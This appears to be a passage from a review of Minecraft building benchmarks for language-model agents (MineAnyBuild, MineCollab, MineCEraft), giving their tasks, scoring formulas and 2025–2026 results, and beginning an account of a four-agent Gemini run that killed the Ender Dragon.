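|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 24 | An invalid position or quantity |
| Items and tools | 10 | Harvesting with a pickaxe |
| Misunderstood context | 7 | An ambiguous request |
| Unclear reference | 6 | "The block I'm looking at" |
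| Navigation | 5 | A destination that moves |

Better questions might have prevented the 13 failures in the third and fourth rows and perhaps some of the navigation failures, but probably not most of the rest. In one case, a fault in the code led the agent to calculate the amount of cobblestone it needed as "NaN", JavaScript's value for an invalid number, and it asked the player to clarify.

GPT-4o asked "Which pickaxe?" during the sessions, but the study does not report how many questions the model asked or should have asked. Players also did much of the clarifying themselves. Five of the eight got a failed task to work by simplifying it, adding details such as coordinates, or guiding the agent by hand.

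In one building task, the instruction left a gap that no template caught. A player wanted a sand pyramid with a base of 5 by 5 blocks, and the agent planned layers 5, 4, 3 and 2 blocks wide with a single block on top. Because blocks fit only into a fixed grid, a layer 4 blocks wide can't be centered on one 5 blocks wide, so this pyramid would be lopsided. Widths of 5, 3 and 1 would have been symmetrical. The player could have said at once which shape they wanted, but the agent would first have had to notice that the instruction was unclear.

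### When the user has no answer

An architect in the corpus can answer a question by looking at the target, and a player who wants a pickaxe knows which kind or can quickly choose. But somebody who asks for a palace may have firm views about the towers and none about the back wall. Asking about the wall gives them a design job they may have hoped to hand over. If they want to be surprised, they will answer "you decide", and the agent has to imagine the details anyway, as in *Creative Agents*.

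Settling everything by conversation would also take too long. At the corpus's average rate, a palace of 500 blocks would need about 650 messages and three hours. A real conversation could be much shorter, because palaces have repeated parts and most users would accept many versions. But the agent would need to ask about the design rather than individual blocks, and that requires some idea of what palaces are like. For example, it has to know that a palace needs an entrance before it can ask where to put it.

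A user with no particular palace in mind can usually still say how big it may be, where it should stand and what the agent must not knock down. A program could check these limits, as with the building briefs of Lee and colleagues, but the limits don't supply a design.

The human builders' habit of building something and then asking "like that?" may suit creative goals better. People can often tell they dislike a dome when they see it, even if they couldn't have described the roof they wanted. An agent could show a rough model or two before placing several hundred blocks. These studies don't test this, because the corpus always has a fixed target and *MineNPC-Task* gives each subtask a test of success. An experiment could recruit users with no design in mind, have the agent show drafts to half of them, and compare how much each group liked the finished palace.

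## MineAnyBuild: testing whether models can plan a building

An agent that knows exactly what the user wants still has to decide where every block goes. *MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests this step on its own. Most earlier tests of spatial ability asked models questions about pictures, such as how far apart two objects are. MineAnyBuild also tests whether a model can write a plan that a program can turn into a building. Its published building scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

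### Five kinds of task

Wei and colleagues collected about 7,000 designs from the Minecraft wiki and GrabCraft, a website where players share their buildings. They added about 500 indoor decorations and kept 483 structures in all, including houses, bridges, ships, animals and cars. They describe the benchmark as having about 4,000 tasks, but the counts in their appendix add up to 4,616.

| Task | Number | What the model receives | Example |
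|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 946 | A description and a picture | Build an apple with a stem of black terracotta |
| Copying | 473 | The position of every block, and a picture | Put red wool at (0,0) and (1,0) in layer 2 |
| Creativity | 1,419 | A short description and a list of materials | Build a wooden house |
| Rotation | 1,728 | Pictures of shapes made of blocks | Find the one shape of four that matches another |
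| Common sense | 50 | A picture of a room or building, and a question | Does a refrigerator belong in this bathroom? |

MineAnyBuild calls the planning task "Executable Spatial Plan Generation" and the copying task "Spatial Understanding". Some planning tasks include instructions for building each part of the structure. In others, the model has to work out the parts from the picture.

The creativity tasks come closest to an abstract goal. They include no picture, and the prompt tells the model to let its imagination "run wild". But the list of materials comes from the original player's building, so the model mainly has to invent the shape.

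### A hut written as numbers

For the planning, copying and creativity tasks, the model writes a three-dimensional array, which is a list of horizontal layers from the ground up. Each layer is a list of rows from north to south, and each row is a list of numbers from west to east. A positive number stands for a material, and −1 stands for air. A Mineflayer program then places the blocks in an empty world.

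The example in the planning prompt is a wooden hut, three blocks wide, three long and four high, with a doorway on the west side. If oak planks are 1, the correct array is:

| Layer | North row | Middle row | South row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Upper wall | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Lower wall | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Floor | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

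The model would write the floor first. The hut uses 32 planks. Each position has three indices, counted from zero, for height, length and width. The bottom of the doorway is at (1, 1, 0), which is one layer up, in the middle row, at the western end.

If a model swaps the last two indices, the doorway moves to (1, 0, 1), in the north wall. A player can still use the hut, but has to walk round to get in. The prompt itself contains this mistake. In its written plan the entrance faces west, but in the array below, the gap is in the north wall.

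Swapping height and length does more damage, because it lays the hut on its side. The hut is now four blocks long and three high, and its doorway is two blocks wide and one high. A Minecraft player is nearly two blocks tall, so they can't walk in. The array still has all 32 planks and the right number of dimensions, so the program builds the hut without reporting an error.

Wei and colleagues considered having models write code instead. They chose arrays because they wanted models to plan a building layer by layer, and expected code for complex buildings to have wrong coordinates. The drawback of an array is that a model has to write a number for every empty space, while a program can fill a whole wall with one loop.

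### How GPT-4.1 scores a building

GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, judges pictures of the finished building, giving grades from 1 to 10 under several headings. A plan that the program can't carry out scores 0. For the planning task, the score is

S = 0.4C + 0.3X + 0.3A,

where *C* is completeness, *X* is complexity and *A* is appearance. The judge also sees the original player's building and is told to treat it as worth 8. For copying, only completeness counts, and the original is worth 10.

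For creativity, there is no original to compare with, and the score is

S = 0.8R + 0.05(C + X + T + A),

where *R* is the grade for creativity and *T* is the grade for structure. A neat, complete but ordinary house with a 3 for creativity and 7 for everything else would get 3.8. A strange ruin with an 8 for creativity and 2 for everything else would get 6.8. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a building was badly planned. On a sample of 50 outputs, GPT-4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with human ratings.

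In some cases, the researchers also compare the plan with the original block by block. If the original has *N* blocks and the plan matches *M* of them, this part of the score is 10M/N. The hut with its doorway in the north wall matches 30 of 32 planks and would get 9.4. A solid lump of 36 planks would get the full 10 because extra blocks don't lower the score, but this comparison counts for at most 5% of the total.

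Rotation questions have a single right answer, so the score is the percentage correct. For common-sense questions, a model compares each answer with one written by a person and grades it out of 10. The overall score is the average of the five task scores, scaled to 100.

### Results from 2025

The table shows the scores out of 10 for four tasks, the percentage of correct answers for rotation, and the overall score out of 100.

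| Model | Planning | Copying | Creativity | Common sense | Rotation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 4.75 | 2.73 | 7.32 | 24.4 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.48 | 5.07 | 3.10 | 6.94 | 17.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.53 | 4.80 | 2.73 | 7.52 | 16.9 | 40.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.21 | 4.63 | 3.24 | 6.90 | 19.8 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.87 | 2.49 | 2.71 | 7.12 | 25.8 | 35.5 |
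| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.63 | 4.19 | 2.44 | 6.82 | 16.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.08 | 2.52 | 2.38 | 7.14 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| **Open** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 6.30 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 5.54 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 5.62 | 20.4 | 19.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 5.66 | 20.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 5.46 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
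| InternVL2.5 2B | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.94 | 19.8 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o came first overall, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the three building tasks, averaging 3.9 to GPT-4o's 3.6. GPT-4o made up the difference by answering more rotation and common-sense questions correctly. Its rotation score is no sign of skill, though. About one in six rotation questions had two possible answers and the rest had four, so guessing would get about 29% right, and every model in the table scored lower than that. So did two newer models tested only on rotation, GPT-4.1 (20.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.0%).

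The open models had at most 8 billion parameters, because the team had no hardware for larger ones, so their low scores may be due more to their size than to their being open. On the planning task, between 28% and 78% of each open model's plans ran, compared with between 86% and 99.6% for the proprietary models. On the copying task, only 74% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's plans ran, because it often wrote arrays with more than three dimensions.

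Plans that didn't run account for little of GPT-4o's low planning score. It produced a working plan 92% of the time, so its working plans averaged about 3.5. Those from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the best open model, averaged about 1.7.

Wei and colleagues also estimated how hard each structure is to build:

D = ln(N + NH + LWH) − 0.4.

*N* is the number of blocks, and *L*, *W* and *H* are the length, width and height. The middle term gives tall buildings a higher difficulty score. Structures that score below 1.8 are easy, and those above 3.8 are hard. The formula is printed with the natural logarithm, which would give even the 32-plank hut a score of 4.9 and make it hard. The researchers presumably used base 10, which gives the hut 1.9. A palace of 1,000 blocks in a space 20 blocks long, 20 wide and 15 high would then score 3.9, just enough to count as hard.

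On a sample of 50 creativity tasks, GPT-4o averaged 4.35 for easy structures, 2.95 for medium ones and 0.10 for hard ones. The judge should give any building it sees at least 1, so most of the plans for hard structures presumably failed to run. The array for the palace would have 6,000 numbers, most of them for air, and one missing bracket could make it unusable. The low score for hard structures may therefore reflect errors in writing out the arrays rather than poor designs.

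### How the plans failed

Wei and colleagues describe three common failures but don't count how often each occurred. Models misunderstood how parts fit together, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet stacked the five Olympic rings instead of laying them flat. They also described a sensible structure in words but then wrote an array that didn't match it, as GPT-4 had done in *Creative Agents*. When a structure was curved, asymmetrical or otherwise complicated, models tended to produce a plain box or a jumble.

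The model never controls a player, so these failures can't come from walking, mining, path-finding or running out of materials. If a building is bad, the model must have misread the request, planned badly or written the wrong numbers, unless the judge made a mistake.

The copying task helps separate these causes, because the instruction already contains the whole design. Even so, the best score was 5.07, compared with 10 for the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 51% of the original's score for copying and 44% for planning (3.48 out of 8). The grades are too rough for an exact comparison, but they suggest that these models lost many of their points through errors in writing the array rather than through poor design.

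The copying prompt may have made this worse by telling models not to give their reasons. Step-by-step reasoning had greatly helped Llama 3 with a similar task in Madge and Poesio's tests. A model that could run code would hardly need to reason about copying, because a few lines of Python can turn a list of coordinates into an array.

MineAnyBuild also gave each model only one attempt and didn't show it the result, so these scores measure planning without feedback. If a model had seen a drawing of its design, as in *Luban*, it could have noticed that a hut was lying on its side.

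### Answering questions and making plans in 2026

Nobody appears to have published MineAnyBuild scores for the models of 2026. In their slides for the 2025 conference, Wei and colleagues listed GPT-4o as the best model, with 41 out of 100. Other studies have since compared newer models on answering spatial questions and on making or changing things in 3D.

The most direct comparison comes from *SpatialAct* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which gave models pictures of rooms and city blocks with layout mistakes, such as a chair stuck in a wall. The models could move, turn or resize objects by typing commands, and saw new pictures after each command. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.5% of questions about spatial relations correctly but fully repaired only 20.6% of scenes. GPT-5.4 answered 82.6% correctly and repaired 3.8%. People repaired 76.3%, although they could drag objects with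 a mouse and didn't have to work out distances as numbers.

Some of this gap comes from the number of steps. When Liu and colleagues asked for a single correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 72.1% of the time. At that rate, it would fix all four mistakes in a scene only 27% of the time. But in 57% of scenes, it also stopped while mistakes remained, so it often failed to detect that the repair was incomplete.

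*Spatial Competence Benchmark* (April 2026) found a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.3% on a group of tasks such as listing the edges of a shape, and 0.2% on building a hemispherical shell from Lego. GPT-5.2 scored 74.7% and 0%. Access to tools raised Gemini's score on the shell to about 16% but didn't help GPT-5.2. There were only eight shell tasks, but the models in MineAnyBuild also failed on curved shapes like this.

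Models may do better when they can write code instead of an array. In *VoxelCodeBench*, Zheng and Bordes (2026) had eight models write Python programs that build objects from small cubes and other simple shapes, and people judged the results. GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the right shape in 87.9% of tasks. It succeeded in 66.7% of tasks that called for precise geometry, such as a helix, and in 97.5% of artistic tasks, such as "create a cat". The open requests were easier to satisfy because many different shapes can pass for a cat. But the artistic results looked worse, averaging 4.9 out of 10 for visual quality, compared with 6.6 for the geometric ones.

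In October 2026, *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) tested five of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on something much larger than a house. Each model got a prompt of about 2,000 words for a floating island made of cubes. The island had to have ten regions, and the prompt described their positions only relative to one another. For example, the volcano had to be away from the desert. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the highest-scoring island, which had working day and night and changing seasons. It got 15 out of 20 for placing the regions, with errors such as highlands that were lower than the jungle. The model that judged the layout made mistakes too, misreading 2 of the 19 pairs of regions it checked. Each model produced only one island, so we don't know how much its score would vary between attempts.

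## MineCollab and MineCEraft: building from a blueprint and building from a brief

MineCollab and MineCEraft require agents to build in the game, whereas MineAnyBuild scored plans without an agent placing any blocks. MineCollab (2025) gives two agents a blueprint with coordinates for every block. MineCEraft, which Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, gives a single agent a short brief, such as "Build an arch bridge", and leaves the agent to decide the details. Both benchmarks run on the agent software MINDcraft, and two models have been tested on both.

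### The shared software

In *Collaborating Action by Action*, White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) turned MINDcraft, which players were already using to run computer companions, into a research platform. MINDcraft gives a language model 47 commands built on Mineflayer. One command hands items to another player, so the model doesn't have to write a program that finds the player, walks over and drops the items. If no command fits, as with most building work, the model describes what needs to be done and MINDcraft prompts it to write Mineflayer code.

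The model perceives the game through text and has to request its inventory or a list of nearby blocks. White and colleagues also tried giving it images and saw little difference in early tests, but they didn't study this rigorously.

### Blueprints for two agents

MineCollab has cooking, crafting and construction tasks. For construction, a program generates blueprints of houses that vary in their number of rooms and materials. White and colleagues divide the materials and tools so that neither agent can finish alone. For example, one agent may have the stone for the base and the other the wood for the roof. The pair has 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the number of rooms.

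The blueprint gives the agents the design, and a command compares one level of the building with it and lists the blocks still to place, with their coordinates. In an excerpt from a run by Llama 3.3 70B, this list has more than 25 entries. The agent walks to the first position, places one block with a command whose documentation warns against using it for structures, and then asks its partner how things are going. At two commands per block, a house could easily take longer than the time allowed.

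The score is roughly the percentage of the blueprint's blocks that are in place at the end. The table shows the averages from April 2025.

| Blueprints | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 36.2 | 30.8 | 19.0 |
| Fewest materials | 36.9 | 37.4 | 21.5 |
| Most materials | 37.8 | 27.0 | 14.3 |
| Fewest rooms | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.1 |
| Most rooms | 38.7 | 27.2 | 12.7 |

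GPT-4o and Llama did worse on more complicated blueprints, while Claude left more than 60% of the blocks unplaced regardless of complexity. Each level of complexity had only about ten blueprints, so small differences mean little. White and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the best quarter of the larger Llama's construction runs. This raised the smaller model's score from 0% to 20%, about the same as the larger model's.

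### How much is lost to teamwork

White and colleagues conclude that communication is the main bottleneck. Their evidence comes from cooking and crafting, where success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. They also report that success dropped by more than 15% when agents had to explain a recipe or plan to each other. But GPT-4o did better on cooking tasks when neither agent had full access to the recipes, completing 83% of them compared with 58% when both had access, though this comparison apparently used very few tasks.

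Construction tasks always used two agents, because larger teams would have cost too much to run. No test gave one agent all the materials, so we can't directly measure how much of a house was missing because the agents had to work together. Teamwork clearly accounted for some of it. On the project's website, White and colleagues show one agent laying the foundation of a church and the other agents destroying it.

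Jian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*, provide a better estimate. They ran MINDcraft's construction tasks again with GPT-4o, but made the agents contact each other only when it was worth the interruption. If simple rules don't settle the matter, the software calculates

S = w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>R</sub>R + w<sub>I</sub>I − w<sub>L</sub>L − w<sub>H</sub>H.

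*C* is how critical the blocked step is, *R* is how much easier the job would be with help, and *I* is how much other work depends on it. *L* is how easily the agent could solve the problem alone, and *H* is a penalty for repeating a request. Each runs from 0 to 3, and the *w*s are weights. An agent that has run out of planks but can craft more gets a low *S* and carries on. One that lacks a redstone component it can't make gets a higher *S* and may ask its partner. A language model decides the cases in between.

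In the original version, 68% of requests for help concerned problems the agent could have solved itself. The new rules cut this to 11%, and the average score rose from 31.1% to 35.7%. On harder tasks that Jian and colleagues designed to force the agents to share materials, the average score rose from 21.5% to 32.8%, while the number of messages fell from 78 to 11.

Poor coordination therefore hurt performance much more when materials were awkwardly divided than on the standard tasks. Even with few needless messages, GPT-4o's teams left nearly two thirds of the standard blueprints unbuilt. Some of the improvement may also have come from a routine that Jian and colleagues added to craft, smelt or collect missing items, rather than from better communication.

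### Why long builds rarely come out faultless

An agent that works alone and places nearly every block correctly will still make mistakes in a large building. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the probability of completing *t* steps without an error as p<sup>t</sup>, where *p* is the probability of getting one step right. If an agent places each block correctly 99% of the time, a 300-block building will be faultless with probability

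0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per block, and the probability becomes

0.999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.74.

It has an even chance of placing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) blocks without a lasting mistake, which is about 69 blocks without repairs and 693 with them. It would build a thousand-block palace faultlessly 37% of the time with repairs and about once in 23,000 attempts without them.

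This calculation assumes that every block has the same independent chance of going wrong, and the same independent chance of being repaired. Agents that write programs don't work like this, because one loop can place a whole wall. If six loops place all 300 blocks and each loop is right 99% of the time, the building is faultless 94% of the time. But when a loop is wrong, it may misplace 50 blocks at once.

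Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that required no planning. Models became less accurate as the task went on, and even less accurate when the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Those wrong answers didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

Repairs aren't independent either. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that a single step that a model consistently gets wrong can make success practically impossible, even with a majority vote over several answers. So there is reason to doubt that a model could repair nine in ten mistakes of every kind.

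MineCollab's low scores probably come from agents running out of time, failing to build whole sections and destroying finished work. Occasional misplaced blocks can't explain them, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get about 297 of 300 blocks right and score 99%. Such errors matter more in MineCEraft, where one floating block is enough to fail a building.

### Turning an open brief into coded checks

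A civil engineering professor designed MineCEraft's tasks, and Lee and colleagues varied the dimensions, materials and wording to produce 723 of them. The tasks include foundations, roofs, houses, bridges and domes. Some have several stages, as when a client orders a three-room house and then wants a fourth room. The prompt includes an instruction not to ask questions, so the agent has to settle any missing details itself.

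The code reads the position and material of every block the agent placed and tests each requirement separately. It doesn't compare the result with a blueprint, because many different buildings can satisfy the same brief.

| Check | What the code tests | Problems it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Whether enough blocks are of the right type, overall or in one part | 455 |
| Shape | Features such as rooms, curves, gaps and symmetry | 563 |
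| Size | Length, width, height or depth | 369 |
| Ground connection | Whether any blocks float | 723 |
| Building order | Whether supporting parts come before what they support | 156 |
| Stability | How much stress the structure is under | 21 |
| Efficiency | How far apart consecutive blocks are | 112 |

To succeed fully, a building has to pass all of the first five checks that apply to it. Stability and efficiency earn a score between 0 and 1 but don't count towards full success.

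One brief is for the concrete frame of a two-storey building, with stairs and an upper floor four blocks above the lower one. The agent can choose the width, the number of columns and the position of the stairs. To test the stairs, the code starts from every place on the ground where a player could stand. It then tries neighbouring spaces at the same level or one block higher until it reaches the upper floor or has nowhere left to go. This test accepts straight stairs, spiral stairs and many other designs.

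Rooms are harder to define. The code takes a horizontal slice through the house at walking height and marks all the empty space connected to the outside. Any empty areas left over count as rooms. A house with an open doorway instead of a door would count as having no rooms, because the outside space would extend through the doorway.

To check building order, the code searches the agent's log for materials that stand for different parts, for example stone for the foundation, then brick for the columns, then oak for the roof. As published, the procedure needs only one block of each in that order. An agent could build most of the roof first and still pass, as long as it then laid a foundation, added a column and placed one more roof block.

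### An arch bridge, check by check

Suppose the brief is for a stone arch bridge with a span of five blocks. The material check confirms that every block is stone. The size check compares the height with any minimum in the brief.

The shape check must confirm that the bridge leaves a gap for the river and curves over it. The code groups touching blocks at ground level into supports. There must be at least two supports, and every pair must be at least the required distance apart. This rejects a solid wall across the river, but it would also reject a sound bridge with two separate legs on each bank, because the legs on the same bank would be too close together.

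To test the curve, the code records the height of the bridge's top surface at each position along its length. If the heights are 1, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 1, a straight line between the first and third positions would be 2.5 blocks high at the second. The bridge is 3 blocks high there, so it bulges above the line as an arch should. Heights of 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would fail because the second position is below the line. The underside has to curve as well. The published procedure is lenient about wide bridges because it accepts a surface if any one row of blocks passes.

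The code then checks for floating blocks. It starts from the blocks on the ground and moves to any block that shares a face with one it has already reached. If it can't reach every block, the bridge fails. An arch made of single blocks touching only at their edges would fail, even if it looked right from the side. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built an arch bridge with floating blocks.

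A separate simulation estimates the bridge's peak von Mises stress, a measure that engineers use to judge how close a material is to giving way. The stability score is

min(1, σ<sub>ref</sub>/σ<sub>max</sub>),

where σ<sub>max</sub> is the peak stress in the agent's structure and σ<sub>ref</sub> is the peak stress in a reference design. For a span of five blocks, the reference is a flat bridge at 7.8 kilopascals. A good arch has a peak of only 5.3, so it gets the full score. In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to support a flat roof on five columns and put the centre column right next to another. The peak stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with 60 for evenly spaced columns, which would give a score of 0.43.

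Building order can't be tested on this bridge, because the code identifies the parts by their materials and here everything is stone.

Lee and colleagues also tried a much simpler task, asking models to draw an arch bridge from the side with one character for stone and another for air. They report that models such as ChatGPT 5 often drew something that wasn't an arch, while image generators drew good ones. Gemini 3's text drawings came closer. The researchers take this as evidence that language models don't truly understand arches. The failures could also mean that a model understands arches but struggles to lay one out on a grid, as GPT-4 struggled to lay out towers and pools in *Creative Agents*.

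### Full success and separate scores

The next table shows the percentage of problems on which each model passed a given check every time the check applied. The last row shows the percentage with full success.

| Check | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 90.1 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| Shape | 37.8 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| Size | 77.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Ground connection | 67.8 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
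| Building order | 98.1 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| All that apply | 39.6 | 38.3 | 26.6 |

Llama 4 Scout, the fourth model in the full test, succeeded on only 3 of the 723 problems. Shape was the hardest check for all three models in the table. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro had similar totals, but GPT-5 mini followed material and size requirements better, while Gemini left fewer blocks floating.

The paper's main results table gives much higher scores for some checks, including 55.8% for Claude's shapes, because it scores each instruction separately. Full success requires every instruction in a problem to be carried out correctly. If Claude builds a good three-room house and then fails to add a fourth room, it gets credit for the first instruction but fails the problem. Full success also requires passing several checks, which lowers the score further, much as adding blocks makes a faultless building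 less likely.

The two tables also differ on building order. The main table gives Claude 96.3% and GPT-5 mini 68.6%, almost the reverse of the figures above. Stricter counting is unlikely to raise GPT-5 mini's score by 30 points, so the models were probably swapped in one of the tables.

Two construction engineers with graduate degrees, three years of field experience and some Minecraft experience worked on MineCEraft-Lite, a selection of 25 tasks. They took three hours on average and solved about 90% of the problems they tried. Comparing that figure with the models' full success on all 723 problems would be unfair if the 25 tasks were easier. Lee and colleagues don't report the models' full success on the smaller set, but they do give separate scores for it.

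| Check | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 87.1 | 71.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| Shape | 52.5 | 47.5 | 60.5 | 64.0 | 99.2 |
| Size | 83.3 | 38.0 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Ground connection | 59.2 | 97.8 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 98.3 |
| Building order | 62.2 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Stability | 67.1 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 67.6 | 93.9 |
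| Efficiency | 54.9 | 69.8 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 95.6 |

The engineers do have an advantage, and it is largest on shape, stability and efficiency. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly matched them on material and size, and Gemini 3 Pro did on ground connection. Some of these scores depend on very few tasks. Building order, for instance, seems to apply to only about five of the 25.

The efficiency score for *n* blocks is *n* − 1 divided by the total distance between each block and the next. A person laying a floor of 10 by 10 blocks would go back and forth, covering a distance of 99 blocks and scoring 1. A typical program has one loop inside another and returns to the same side before each new row, which makes the distance 180 and the score 0.55. This explains why most of the models scored almost exactly 0.55. The extra distance adds hardly any time in this test, because the software places blocks instantly with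 a game command.

That command also makes MineCEraft much easier than MineCollab in one respect. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were tested on both. On MineCollab, they placed only 31% and 19% of the blocks when given every coordinate. On MineCEraft-Lite, they scored 84% and 86% for ground connection and more than 50% for shape. These scores measure different things, but they suggest that the agents missed many of MineCollab's blocks because they had to walk, share materials and work within a time limit, rather than because they had difficulty with the design. Because of the command, MineCEraft's results also don't measure how well an agent would build if it had to climb its own walls.

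### The 56-plank cabin

The models did better than the engineers when asked to build the largest possible single-room cabin from 56 oak planks. Lee and colleagues' solution is a hollow cube four blocks wide:

4<sup>3</sup> − 2<sup>3</sup> = 56.

A solid outer cube would contain 64 blocks, and leaving out the middle 8 makes the room. The models often found this answer, while neither engineer did, even after several attempts. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can outperform people on spatial problems that a formula solves.

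But the cube has no door, and it is the largest cabin only if a cabin must be a sealed box with its own wooden floor. A builder could instead use the ground as the floor and put walls two blocks high around a 3-by-3 space. The walls would take 32 planks and a flat roof 25, so with two planks removed for a doorway, the total would be 55. This cabin has 18 blocks of space inside instead of 8, and a player can get in. The engineers may have been trying to build something like this. The paper's checks for such tasks count the planks and measure the outside dimensions, but don't test for a door.

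### Wording and the system prompt

Small changes in wording affected the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 built roofs and columns, its material score was 100% with the verb "construct", 50% with "build" and 25% with "create". Its shape score was 100% with "construct" and 50% with the other two. The model may associate "construct" with engineering and so follow the specification more closely, but the percentages are so round that each probably comes from only a few tasks.

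Lee and colleagues say that the models were less sensitive to technical terms, but their figures for Claude are mixed. When they replaced the abbreviation SOMD with "slab on metal deck", Claude's shape score stayed at 66.7%, but its stability score fell from 66.7% to 16.7%.

Adding "Let's think step by step" didn't improve efficiency on a task to build a foundation. Telling the models to think about the order of the blocks and the path between them raised the score from 58.3% to 79.2% for Claude and GPT-5 mini and to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the models could evidently plan a better route when specifically prompted to.

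The main results also depend on an instruction to be "very brief" in responses, which MineCEraft inherited from MINDcraft. Brevity suits a game companion, but a model doing engineering may need to work things out before it answers. Without this instruction, all three models scored 100% for building order on the 25 tasks. Gemini's shape score rose from 47.5% to 65.6%, but its ground connection score fell from 97.8% to 80.0%. Claude's shape score fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. The published scores therefore apply to one particular prompt, and a better one might have raised the totals.

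### What MineCEraft can't measure

The engineers could see their buildings, while the models worked only from text. A person can see a gap in a dome, but a model has to find it in a list of blocks or work it out from its own code. Removing Luban's visual check had greatly lowered its ratings, so images might help these models too. Lee and colleagues leave that test to future work.

The study's models are also older than those of late 2026. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, its newest Claude model, only on the 25-task version, where the model scored 62.3% for shape. Newer models have managed much longer jobs through Mineflayer, including the Ender Dragon run, for which Faldor and colleagues report 2,783 programs, but there are no published MineCEraft scores for these models.

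Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a building can pass every check and still be poor. Some of their briefs depend on what a client would normally mean. When asked for a five-bed house, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied five beds, while an engineer took the request to mean five bedrooms. A model allowed to ask the client could have settled this.

The briefs that Lee and colleagues call creative also have coded tests. One is for a building with no axis of symmetry, and the code checks whether the building matches its own mirror image. An engineer made a thoroughly irregular building, while the two models arranged symmetrical parts unevenly. A plain box with one extra block near a corner would also pass, and the test cannot rank these three kinds of building.

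## General-purpose models in 2026: the Ender Dragon run and open-ended goals

In autumn 2026, general-purpose models played Minecraft for hours or days at a time, with much less help than Voyager had needed in 2023. A team of four agents killed the Ender Dragon, a result that could be checked in the server's log. Fifty agents with the goal of building a thriving civilization spent most of their three hours in shelters, short of food. The runs differed in many ways besides their goals, so the vaguer goal may not explain the second result.

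### Four agents and one paragraph

Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind started four Gemini 4 Argon agents in a new, randomly generated survival world. The instructions about the game were one paragraph and a note that the agents were a team. According to the paragraph, killing the Ender Dragon was the only criterion for success, and the agents could use any means within the rules of survival mode and divide the work themselves. Cheat commands were off, and nobody intervened during the run.

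Each agent was the same kind of coding agent that Google uses for software work. It had its own cloud machine, a place to store code and a memory that it partly shared with the others. It acted in the game by writing and running one Mineflayer program after another. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each agent had a program running about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing code. The agents could also talk through the game's chat.

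Voyager's software proposed tasks, checked results and stored working programs. The Gemini agents had no such software, but they had general instructions to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools and record what they learned. They ended up keeping 42 helper functions available between programs. Nineteen minutes into the run, for example, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function with the fix appears in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs.

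The agents also had web search. None of their programs used the network, and they didn't mention any web source in chat, though this doesn't completely rule out a search outside the game.

### From bare hands to the End

The agents played as janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame. Ten minutes after the first program, janesick proposed a division of labour, and auratian replied with a different one. The team soon settled into roles. Gyldenia looked for food and beds, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick made iron tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the Nether.

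| Time into the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether |
| About 5 h 30 min | A shared chest holds 15 ender pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | Janesick calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The team opens the portal to the End |
| About 21 h | Auratian points out that crystals are healing the dragon |
| 26 h 35 min | The team destroys the last crystal |
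| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

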